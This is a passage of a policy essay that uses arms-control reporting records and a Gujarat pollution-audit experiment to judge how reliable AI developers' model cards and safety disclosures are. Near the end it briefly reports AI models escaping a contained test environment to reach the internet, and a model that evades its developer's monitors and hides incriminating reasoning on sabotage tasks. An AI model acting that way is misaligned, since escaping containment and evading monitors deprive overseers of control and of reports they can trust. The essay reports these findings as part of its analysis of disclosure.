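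Tolerance can cause delay even where nobody is cheating. In 2005, the IAEA's board revised the old agreement for states with little nuclear material. The 11 states without a safeguards conclusion still have not adopted the new text or given up the old one, though they may just have put it off.

The objection is strong if corrections never carry a penalty. A sensible compromise is to waive penalties until an inspector asks about the matter, allow a short period to answer, and then impose penalties that grow with time. Inspectors would still struggle to tell a voluntary correction from one made because a government knew they were getting close, but a government that waited would risk a penalty.

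The OPCW gave Syria a 90-day deadline and later suspended its rights until it completed a list of measures. In November 2025, according to the OPCW, members allowed the Executive Council to decide whether to restore those rights, taking account of any progress. The change gives the new government some credit for partial cooperation, which seems right because it did not write the false declaration and may be unable to complete the old list quickly.

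### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on truthful reporting comes from outside arms control. The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, well below the roughly 40,000 that a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

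Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a different system for two years. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers rechecked a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
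- In the second year, the auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also took readings at factories that had stayed in the old system. There, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a factory met the pollution standard. Auditors reported 73 percent of the factories as just under the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 19 percent just under it and 59 percent above it.

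The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, from 29 percent of readings to roughly 5 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported higher pollution under the new one. Since the auditors were the same, the incentives must have mattered. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the new system also cut the factories' emissions by 28 percent, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

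The share of factories that submitted audits hardly changed, so a regulator could not have seen the improvement from submission rates alone. About 70 percent filed in each year under the new system, compared with 74 and then 64 percent under the old one.

Heavy penalties had not been enough to make the audits truthful. Under the rules, an auditor could lose its licence for filing false reports, and in the year before the study the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. But the regulator thought the audits too unreliable to use, so a false audit was unlikely to get anyone into trouble. The threat of punishment may even have made a favourable audit more valuable to factories.

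At a recheck rate of 20 percent, an auditor who invented five independent readings would face a 67 percent chance that the engineers rechecked at least one of them. Auditors also could not win future business by being lenient, because the factories no longer chose them.

The study does not show how much each change contributed, because the researchers tested all four together. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the pay change mattered. But auditors in the new system had already reported more pollution than those in the old one during the first year, when there was no stated penalty for inaccuracy. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, which seems plausible. For example, rechecks would do less good if factories could still reward a lenient auditor.

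Success was also probably easier in this setting than in arms control. Engineers could return to the same chimney within days and measure the same thing, and the state regulator could shut factories down. The experiment tested outside auditors, whereas parties make most declarations themselves. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, with factories paying a fixed price. This shows that a regulator can run such a system, but it is not a second test of whether the system works.

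### Which features have the best evidence

The table ranks the main design features by how strong the evidence is that they affect truthfulness, not by how large the effect might be.

| Rank | Feature | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent checkers, random rechecks and pay for accuracy, used together | Randomised experiment in Gujarat | One industry, and no separate test of each part |
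| 2 | Access to sites, with measurement and sampling | Exposed false or incomplete declarations in North Korea, Iran and Syria | Shows detection, not how many lies it prevented |
| 3 | Records that the reporter does not control | Suppliers' records exposed Iraq's germ programme; trading partners' reports reveal mismatches | Many mismatches are innocent |
| 4 | Wider declarations | The Additional Protocol gives inspectors more to compare | States choose whether to join |
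| 5 | Free correction of mistakes | Simple incentive argument; routine use by inspectors | No comparison with a stricter system, and a risk of delay |
| 6 | Penalties without reliable checks | The honesty condition shows why penalties should matter | Failed in Gujarat and did not make Assad's government tell the truth |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. Strong cases support both sampling and outside records, so I would not put much weight on the gap between them.

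Penalties rank last only when used alone. The honesty condition depends on both the chance of detection (*p*) and the size of the penalty (*F*), and the bonuses in Gujarat worked alongside rechecks. Fear of punishment might also keep some governments from ever filing a false report, and the record would not show those cases, so it is biased against finding that penalties deter. Still, a body that can afford only one improvement should probably choose random checks, because a penalty has no effect on a liar who does not expect to be checked.

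## Whether the experience of states carries over to AI companies

The arms control record can help predict how AI developers will report only if they report under conditions like those states faced. The argument that they do has four premises: the reporting party knows the truth, gains by hiding part of it, cannot be checked by its readers, and answers to no strong authority. All four held for the Soviet biological weapons programme, which the Soviet Union's reports left out entirely. If they also hold for AI developers, the developers' reports should have similar faults.

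The premises fit companies less well than states. Developers, like governments, gain by leaving things out of their disclosures. But developers often know less about their models than governments know about their weapons, outsiders can test some of their products, and courts have powers over them that no inspector has over a state.

### What developers know about their models

A developer cannot tell from a model's design what it will be able to do, whereas a government can count its missiles. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) noted in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that a model's abilities are not obvious after training, and that developers often discover new ones only through further testing. Their paper reported on a workshop whose participants included staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

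A government's leaders can also be unaware of its programs, as the White House partly was of the secret American germ research, but someone in the government knew about that work. With an AI model, there may be nobody who knows it has a particular ability until a test or a user brings it out.

An honest report can be wrong. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and the developer's tests would reveal it 60 percent of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls only to 0.08/0.88, or about 9 percent. If the tests would reveal it only 30 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 15 percent. In both cases the developer can truthfully write that it found nothing.

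A government with a stockpile of nerve agent doesn't need to search for it, but an AI developer has to test its models to find out what they can do. A developer can avoid disclosing a problem by testing less, which is easier than lying and much harder to punish. States rarely have this option, so a reader of an AI report needs to know how hard the developer looked.

### What they gain by leaving things out

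Governments mostly hide weapons from enemies, while companies want to keep technical secrets from rivals and may also want to keep embarrassing findings from regulators, customers and people who might sue. Both have reason to hide things, though a company usually has less at stake than a government that fears invasion.

Companies also have a reason to exaggerate, because capable models attract customers. A developer might advertise a model's skill at finding software flaws and play down how useful that skill is to hackers. States sometimes boast too, though few arms control declarations also serve as marketing. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that deterrence and prestige give a government reasons to announce a nuclear weapon once it has one.

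Models also change faster than weapons. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), a study of inspection rules in 33 treaties, puts the cycle of change in AI at 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work. Fast change should make some secrets easier for companies to give up, since a technique that is valuable today may be common knowledge next year.

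But it also weakens deterrence. In the chemical plant example, a penalty of about 3.5 times the gain was enough to deter a ten-year lie. With the same 2.5 percent annual chance of detection, a company that needs to hide an omission for only 18 months has about a 4 percent chance of being caught, so the penalty would have to be about 26 times the gain to deter it. This figure is probably too high, because emails and test logs outlast the model and can still expose the omission later.

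### Who can check

Outsiders can test a released model and compare the results with what its developer disclosed. This is a big advantage over arms control, where outsiders could not check the Soviet Union's annual reports by sending questions to its laboratories.

The comparison is imperfect, though. Shoker and colleagues noted that model cards often describe the base model, while the public gets a version with further safety training. Outsiders also cannot test a model that a company uses only internally. Nuclear safeguards likewise had their worst failures in places that inspectors did not see. According to Baker, Iraq ran its secret programme in buildings next to the facilities that inspectors were visiting.

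Checking a model also takes more skill than checking a stockpile. A nuclear inspector does not need to be as capable as the plant's operator, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that somebody verifying an AI capability does. This seems too strong for showing that a model has a dangerous ability, since one dangerous answer is enough. It is much more plausible for showing that a model *lacks* an ability, because a weak tester could get the same clean result from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Leklem and Maheshwari also expect recruitment to be difficult, because international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

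Outsiders can still check companies, which are used to having some of their self-reports audited. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that many financial audits test whether accounts are correct and complete, just as the IAEA tests states' declarations. But such checks can be worthless if the company picks and pays the checker, as the Gujarat experiment showed.

### Whom companies answer to

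A judge can force a company to hand over its files, whereas inspectors had to ask Assad's government for documents. Investors can sue if a company misleads them. An employee who wants to expose something can talk to a regulator or a journalist without having to flee the country as Pasechnik did.

The law gives such employees some protection. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS of nine laws, bills and other sets of rules for the most advanced AI developers, found whistleblower protections in all but New York's law and the voluntary commitments that 20 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

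Authority over the reports themselves is much weaker. According to CSIS, California's SB 53 leaves outside evaluation optional and requires developers only to disclose whether they used it. Illinois has made outside evaluation compulsory. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* says that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", with no dedicated regulator and no required independent audit. The analysis scores the law against a demanding list of principles, so the low scores matter less than the lack of a dedicated regulator and a required audit.

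Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, argues that AI companies do not answer to arms control bodies, even though some companies now hire specialists to stop their models from helping people make chemical weapons.

Authority also varies by country. NIPP, an American defence think tank, argues that firms in the United States would obey international rules on AI because courts stand behind them, while China would cheat. It compares China with Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and with the Soviet Union, which is weak evidence about private companies today. Still, a company's reports are likely to be more reliable where courts are independent and employees can speak freely, so findings about American developers may not apply to Chinese ones.

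### A dozen firms and 189 states

Only about a dozen companies build the most advanced models, which makes their filing rates hard to interpret. If each of 12 companies had a 70 percent chance of filing, the rate would have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points from chance alone, compared with about 3 points for 189 states. A fall from ten companies filing to eight might therefore be due to chance.

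However, a small number of companies is easier to oversee. One office could read a dozen reports closely and question each author, while the biological weapons treaty's four support staff could not do that for 117 reports in six languages.

Having few parties to an agreement does not guarantee strong checks. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. New START scored 57 and its predecessor START I scored 59, compared with 19 for the Biological Weapons Convention. The researchers chose the weights in the score, but a gap that large probably doesn't depend on them. The paper attributes the strong checks in treaties between Washington and Moscow to both sides wanting rigorous verification and being able to demand it. AI companies have no comparable right to inspect one another.

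Miars and colleagues think reporting duties and checks activated by set triggers could carry over to AI. They expect deep access to systems and training data to be much harder to obtain. If they are right, AI oversight will adopt the arms control measures that are easiest to agree on and least able to expose a false report.

### Published lessons and their critics

Researchers have applied nuclear history to AI for about a decade. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 such works and found that many use the comparison in ways that don't require the two technologies to be alike. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failures, or use the radical proposals of the 1940s to make bold ideas about AI seem worth discussing. Predicting the reliability of AI companies' disclosures from the record of states does require companies and states to be alike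 in whatever makes their reports unreliable, though not in much else.

Many critics of the analogy with arms control judge it as a model for governing AI, not as evidence about self-reporting. *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) responds to calls for an AI version of the IAEA. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues against a nuclear-style system on the grounds that AI has uses throughout the economy, needs no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium, and gains strategic value gradually, whereas a country either has the bomb or doesn't. These are good reasons to doubt that governments can stop AI from spreading, but they have little bearing on whether a company will leave a bad test result out of its report.

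Koonin (2026) makes a more relevant criticism, arguing that the difficulty of verification makes enforcement fundamentally different for AI than for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. If so, AI self-reports should be less reliable than the better arms control declarations, which were open to inspection.

Shaw, Herzog and Potter write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that AI fits poorly with treaties that limit things states can define and monitor. Leklem and Maheshwari contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of chips, which can train either a medical model or a cyberweapon. An inspector would have to judge whether an AI model's ability is dangerous, which is harder than establishing whether a substance is present.

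The biological weapons treaty is probably a better guide to AI than the nuclear ones, because biological research, like AI, mixes harmless and dangerous work, happens largely in private laboratories, and is hard to count. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. They warn that military AI could end up like the biological treaty, relying on voluntary reports that nobody verifies. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) links the treaty's failure to detect the Soviet programme to overreliance on self-reporting.

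The boundaries for AI may not stay unclear. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* observes that the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear work was also unclear at first. Governments negotiated it, and most proliferation crises involved disputes over where it lay.

Baker is more optimistic. He argues that, with enough preparation, verifying large training runs through the chips they use would pose problems no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already managed. Every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one, so today's weak AI rules could still become stronger. Baker did most of this work as a contractor for OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer, but the history is easy to check.

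In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) is more doubtful. He calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic", because rivals who expect a lasting lead from winning the AI race may have no reason to accept restraint. He also describes a vicious circle in which monitors learn secrets along with signs of compliance, so the monitored side shares less, which raises doubts and leads to demands for more intrusive monitoring. Daley is writing about governments, but a company that fears its rivals faces the same choice about how much to reveal each time it writes a report.

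### Five predictions

The table lists five predictions about AI disclosures. Each is based on a finding from arms control and could turn out to be wrong.

| Prediction | Arms control finding | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Filing is high among early supporters and slips as duties widen | 83% of the Arms Trade Treaty's original reporters filed for 2024, compared with about half of later members | Companies that come under a duty later file as often as the early ones |
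| Detail disappears first where rivals could use it | States left out the numbers of some weapons sent to Ukraine but published other transfers | Embarrassing details vanish while details useful to rivals remain |
| Reports stay thin until a named reader asks follow-up questions | Biological reports, which no official body reviews, have kept the same gaps for decades; Syria amended its chemical declaration about 20 times under questioning | Reports become fuller without such a reader, or stay thin despite one |
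| Serious omissions surface through outsiders or accidents, and late | Defectors, foreign intelligence and lost wars helped to expose most of the known false declarations | Developers or routine checks bring most omissions to light promptly |
| Reporters read vague thresholds in their own favour | The United States reportedly left secret germ projects that it considered defensive out of its reports | Companies facing an unclear rule usually report anyway |

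The prediction about filing concerns who is reporting, so filing rates need to be calculated separately for early and late companies. If the early companies stopped filing, that would more closely resemble the decline of the UN Register. Duties can also expand by requiring each company to disclose more, but arms control offers almost no evidence about that kind of expansion. The prediction is more likely to hold for voluntary pledges than for legal duties, because a law with fines might bring in companies that would have ignored a pledge.

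Details useful to rivals should be the first that companies leave out of their disclosures, because publishing them hurts a company even if it has done nothing wrong. For an AI developer, those details are probably the size of a training run and the methods behind it. If a company omits a failed safety test, its motive is hard to judge, because the result may be embarrassing and also reveal something about the model. A clearer test would compare how companies report details that are only useful to rivals, such as the number of chips, with how they report details that are only embarrassing, such as a missed safety deadline. A company's stated reason for withholding information also deserves some caution, because some states kept their arms trade reports private in the same years that they sent the UN Register a public one.

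In the prediction about thin reports, a reader means someone the company must answer. Control Arms analyses arms trade reports every year, yet most still lack detail. Syria is an extreme case because its questioners already suspected it of hiding weapons, and ordinary companies may respond to questions more readily. A 200-page report is still thin if it does not explain which version of the model the developer tested or how hard the developer tried to bring out dangerous abilities.

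Baker's history is the best support for the prediction about late exposure. He found that the older nuclear safeguards agreements failed to reveal secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, and that inspectors depended on tips from national intelligence agencies to find them. But inspectors caught North Korea's false plutonium figure within a year, and Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear systems. The prediction therefore applies where nobody has a right to inspect.

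Thirteen years is too long a scale for measuring lateness when a developer replaces its model after one year. For AI, an omission should count as late if it emerges after the model's release, when people have already relied on the report. Lateness is the least certain part of the five predictions, because employees can talk more safely than Soviet scientists could, and outsiders can start testing a model on the day it comes out. As with states, the evidence will not include omissions that nobody has found.

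Vague thresholds cause problems even when reporters are honest. Participants in the workshop that Shoker and colleagues described could not agree on which model behaviours would count as an "incident". Daley raises a similar question about how to add up a training run spread across several sites. But a developer could also evade a precise rule by splitting training among several providers to stay under the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens this to splitting bank transactions to avoid automatic reports. If companies under-report as often under precise rules as under vague ones, vagueness is not the main problem.

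A company that decides an event falls below the reporting threshold files nothing, so most interpretations of the rules that favour the company leave no public record. The best test cases are events that became public in some other way, because outsiders can then compare what happened with what the company reported.

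## Model cards: whether they appear, what they omit and whether they are right

Model cards do best on submission. Large American developers now usually publish a card when they release a major model, although they were late with several in 2025. Chinese developers rarely publish safety results at all. Cards do worse on completeness, and outsiders have checked too few of the reported results to judge their accuracy.

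### Late and missing cards

In 2025 OpenAI, Google and xAI all released important models before the card was ready, or without one.

| Model | Release | Card |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Mid-April |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | None at launch |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August |

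Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the most criticism, because Google had promised the White House in 2023, and governments at a summit in 2024, that it would publish this kind of report. Fortune (2025) reported in early April that there was no card. Google published a six-page card about a week later. Kevin Bankston, of the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington, called the documentation "meager", according to Fortune. Google denied that it had broken its commitments and said a fuller technical report would follow. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) quotes experts who complained that Google had left out key safety results.

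OpenAI never published a model card for GPT-4.1, and EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* also lists the card as missing. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That may be fair, since the company had stronger models at the time, but it meant that OpenAI decided which of its own models should have a card, much as the United States decided for itself which germ research counted as biodefence.

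Delays of a few weeks matter more for model cards than in arms control. If a model is its company's best for six months, a card published six weeks late is missing for almost a quarter of that time, while journalists and customers are forming their opinions.

These cases don't give a submission rate, because nobody keeps a list of the models that should have a card, as the secretariat of the Arms Trade Treaty does for the parties that owe a report. The closest thing to a count covers China. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of them. Nine of those results were available by launch, about 1 percent of all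 releases. For 813 models it found no safety disclosure of any kind.

The true picture is probably a little better than that. The 857 models must include many minor variants, and many of the older ones were too weak to cause much concern. The companies may also have run tests and kept the results private. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that Chinese rules on content labelling and incident reporting give firms there more baseline accountability in some respects than Western firms have, so the government may know things that the public does not. But even if only one release in ten was important enough to need a card, the 31 results would cover at most about a third of those.

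### What California's law changed

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, it requires developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report at or before the release of a new or substantially modified model. An ordinary system card meets this requirement, based on the statute's text on CounselStack.

The timing rule addresses what went wrong with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and there are some signs that developers now meet it. OpenAI released a safety report together with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and has published system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) in May, the same month Google introduced the model, according to eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here* (2026). The main public complaints about American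 cards in 2026 have been about their contents. For example, the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleges that OpenAI's cards omit risk ratings the company had promised, which OpenAI disputes (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026).

It is hard to give the law much credit. Most major American models already had a card at launch before 2026, and after the criticism of 2025 Google might have published its cards more promptly anyway. Compliance is also hard to check, because the duty depends on training compute, which most developers keep secret. If a model appears without a card, outsiders often can't tell whether its developer broke the law or fell below the threshold.

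The law requires fairly little detail. A committee analysis for the California Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Developers that pass the compute threshold but earn less than $500 million a year need only produce a high-level report, and the statute encourages them to follow industry best practice without requiring it. Companies don't have to publish a card for a model they use only internally. Large developers instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

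### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The best evidence on completeness comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published three times since 2023. The index scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no questions about its main foundation model (a large model that companies can adapt to many uses), with one point for each adequate disclosure. It covers more than model cards, because developers can also earn points for disclosures on their websites, in their terms of use or in reports they write for the researchers.

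In the 2025 edition, 34 questions cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 cover what happens after release. One question is whether a developer has published the code and prompts that others would need to repeat its risk tests. Another is whether the developer measures how much its training data overlaps with its test questions.

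For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers scored every question separately and then settled their differences. They disagreed on 138 of 1,300 scores, or about 11 per company. The researchers then sent each company its draft scores, and the company could point to information they had missed or publish something new. One of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the scores were final.

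The researchers award a point when a company discloses something, whether or not the disclosure is true, so a developer could score very well with a card full of errors. A company that lacks a figure because its cloud provider holds it can still earn the point by explaining that and naming the provider. Explaining gaps in this way also makes arms trade reports more useful.

### Three averages that don't make a trend

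The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025. Each round measured something different, so the scores alone don't show that openness rose and then fell.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of the information | Researchers searched public material | Companies sent in reports | 7 companies sent reports; researchers searched for the other 6 |
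| Questions | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same questions as the first edition, and the average score rose by 21 points. This time, however, the researchers asked developers to send in reports, which contained information on an average of 16.6 questions that had not been public before. If each of these earned a point, the companies would have scored about 41 on what they had already published, so most of the improvement came from asking for the reports. Readers still gained new information, because the reports were public.

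In 2025 the researchers replaced more than half of the questions and tightened others. A company could previously earn a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Some questions became easier. For example, companies now need to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them. The net effect on scores is unknown, and the nine unchanged questions are too few for a separate comparison.

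The group of companies changed as well. The researchers scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and these four averaged only 21.5 points. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49:

(13 × 40.69 − 26 − 32 − 14 − 14) / 9 ≈ 49

The newcomers therefore account for about half of the 17-point fall. The rest, a drop from 58 to 49, combines the effects of harder questions, a different set of returning companies and any real loss of openness.

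Some of the drop in scores was probably real. Seven of the nine companies assessed in both years scored lower in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost 2, 5 and 6 points, which is not much given that two careful scorers can disagree on 11 questions. OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, so part of its drop may reflect a refusal to take part. IBM and Writer scored higher.

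Rankings within a single round are more trustworthy, because every company faces the same questions. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and fifth and sixth in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The 2025 average describes few companies well. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The top three companies averaged 78, the next seven 36 and the last three 15. The top three sell mainly to other businesses, whose lawyers and auditors presumably ask more questions than ordinary users do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle group. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see little reward for a high one. IBM's score shows that a developer can disclose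 nearly everything the index covers and stay in business, though IBM's models are much smaller than the leading ones and it has fewer secrets to protect.

As of early December 2026, the 2025 edition appears to be the latest. It covers models that were current in May 2025, so it can't show whether SB 53 has made model cards more complete.

### What the cards leave out

The 2025 scores show which parts of a model card developers usually fill in. The table gives the number of companies, out of 13, that disclosed each item.

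| Disclosure | Companies |
|---|---|
| Results of ability tests at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts to repeat those tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the risk tests | 1 |
| Measured effect of safeguards | 3 |
| Names of outside parties hired to test for risks | 5 |

At release, developers were three times as likely to publish ability results as risk results. Wan and colleagues' explanation is that good ability scores attract customers, while risk results could help someone sue the company.

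The missing figure on overlap is a serious gap in the ability results too. If test questions appear in the training data, a model may have memorised the answers, in which case a high score is weak evidence that it can solve new problems. No company published enough for readers to judge whether this had happened.

Cards have become much longer since then, but they are still hard to use. In early September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released new models within about a week of each other. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, tried to compare them and found that the laboratories often test different things. When two of them report the same test, they may use different versions, tools or settings. Most models also score near the top on several familiar tests, so small differences mean little. Arms Trade Treaty reports have a similar problem because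 states can report either authorised or actual transfers, but they at least choose between those two options on a common form.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute came to a similar view in December 2025. They found that companies gave too little attention to some major kinds of risk, did not adequately test whether their results would hold outside the test setting, and used outside reviewers who were not truly independent. The lack of independence matters most for accuracy, since auditors in Gujarat reported false readings when the factories chose and paid them.

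One recent card did much better. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse and published evaluation details with it. Until then platforms had relied on a few such classifiers whose makers revealed almost nothing about how well they worked. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) concluded that users finally had the critical information they needed to use such a system well. One of the reviewers, Margaret Mitchell, led the 2019 paper that proposed model cards, so their praise carries some weight. The reviewers had pressed the industry for this evidence before OpenAI supplied it.

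### Checking whether cards are right

Two well-known checks from 2025 found that a developer's headline result did not describe the model that the public received.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the research group Epoch AI, which built the test, ran the public version and got about 10 percent. Epoch AI used a newer set of problems, and it suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger setup or more computing power. The same month Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick's very high position on a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released ranked far lower.

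Both numbers were probably true of some model, but a reader who took them to describe the released product would have been badly misled, much like a reader of Britain's averaged figure for Typhoon exports. Both came from launch announcements rather than model cards, but cards report the same kinds of test, and developers often test more than one version of a model.

Checks like these are rare because outsiders seldom have what they need. Only two of the 13 companies in the 2025 index had published the code and prompts for their ability tests, and only IBM had done so for risk tests. Outsiders who use their own prompts can get a different score even if neither they nor the company made a mistake.

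Chance adds to the difficulty. If a model has an 80 percent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points, and the gap between two runs has a standard deviation of about 5.7. Two runs would differ by 10 points or more roughly one time in ten, even if both were reported honestly. A single rerun can therefore expose a large exaggeration like the one for o3, but not a small one.

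Some results are nearly impossible for outsiders to check. Possessing the images that OpenAI's classifier detects is a crime in most countries, so few people could legally repeat its tests. Rodriguez and colleagues could judge whether the card included the information it should, but reviewing a card's contents can't establish whether its numbers are true.

Governments have more access and sometimes run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable Chinese model. It found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models, but that the model might resist attacks better than other Chinese models of its kind. CAISI ran new tests instead of checking what the developer had published. Most Chinese models have no published safety results to check, so such tests make up for missing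 reports. Government testers may also have their own interests. When NIST, which houses CAISI, announced an earlier evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the US commerce secretary presented it as proof that American AI dominates.

SB 53 gives some protection against outright lies by forbidding "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith (Public.Law). The rule does not cover an inflated mathematics score. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the honesty condition, if a false statement were worth $10 million to a developer and the fine were the only cost, the state would have to catch more than 10/11 of such statements, or about 91 percent, for honesty to be more profitable. Lawsuits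 and lost customers would add to the cost, probably by much more than the fine.

The law's designers intended to pair disclosure with verification. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California trusts companies to disclose their evidence because they hold much of the expertise, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. They also think the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Until it does, a system card is closer to an unchecked biological weapons report than to a nuclear declaration that inspectors can verify.

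### Findings that hurt the developer

Developers sometimes publish results that make them look bad. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet, according to Forlini. The company might have struggled to keep the escape secret, because it could have left traces on other people's systems.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. In the system card, the company reported that the model could avoid incriminating itself in its written reasoning and could evade the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Outsiders would have had much more trouble discovering this. OpenAI maintained that these abilities had little or nothing to do with recurrent depth, a new technique it had used, but outsiders can't easily check that claim.

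These reports are good evidence that companies don't publish only what flatters them. Both results are also probably accurate, since a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product. A reader can therefore take a reported failure on a safety test more or less at face value, but has less reason to trust a pass, which depends on how hard the developer looked for problems.

But two admissions can't show how often companies disclose unwelcome findings. A reader would see two published findings whether a company had made two unwelcome discoveries and published both, or had made twenty and published the two that hurt it least. Alarming findings may also help a company make a political case. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for federal regulation and for government help in arranging a treaty with China to slow AI development.

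Some apparent confessions also serve as advertising. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the top level on its scale, meaning the model can carry out advanced attacks on its own. The rating is a warning to regulators, but customers who want a model that is very good with software may read it as a recommendation. The finding about evading monitors is much better evidence of candour, because customers seem unlikely to buy a model for its ability to hide what it is doing.

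### Three predictions

Early supporters have not behaved like the original members of the Arms Trade Treaty, most of which kept filing. Fourteen developers sent reports to the index in 2024, but only seven did in 2025, all of which had reported the year before. Some of the others had changed their business, and one company that declined said its team was too busy. The researchers had also made the questions harder, which fits the part of the prediction about widening duties. Google and OpenAI backed voluntary safety pledges early but published model cards late or not at all in 2025. The UN Register is the better parallel, because it declined when governments that used to report stopped. The prediction was partly right, since Chinese developers file less than the American companies that started earlier, but it was too optimistic about the early group.

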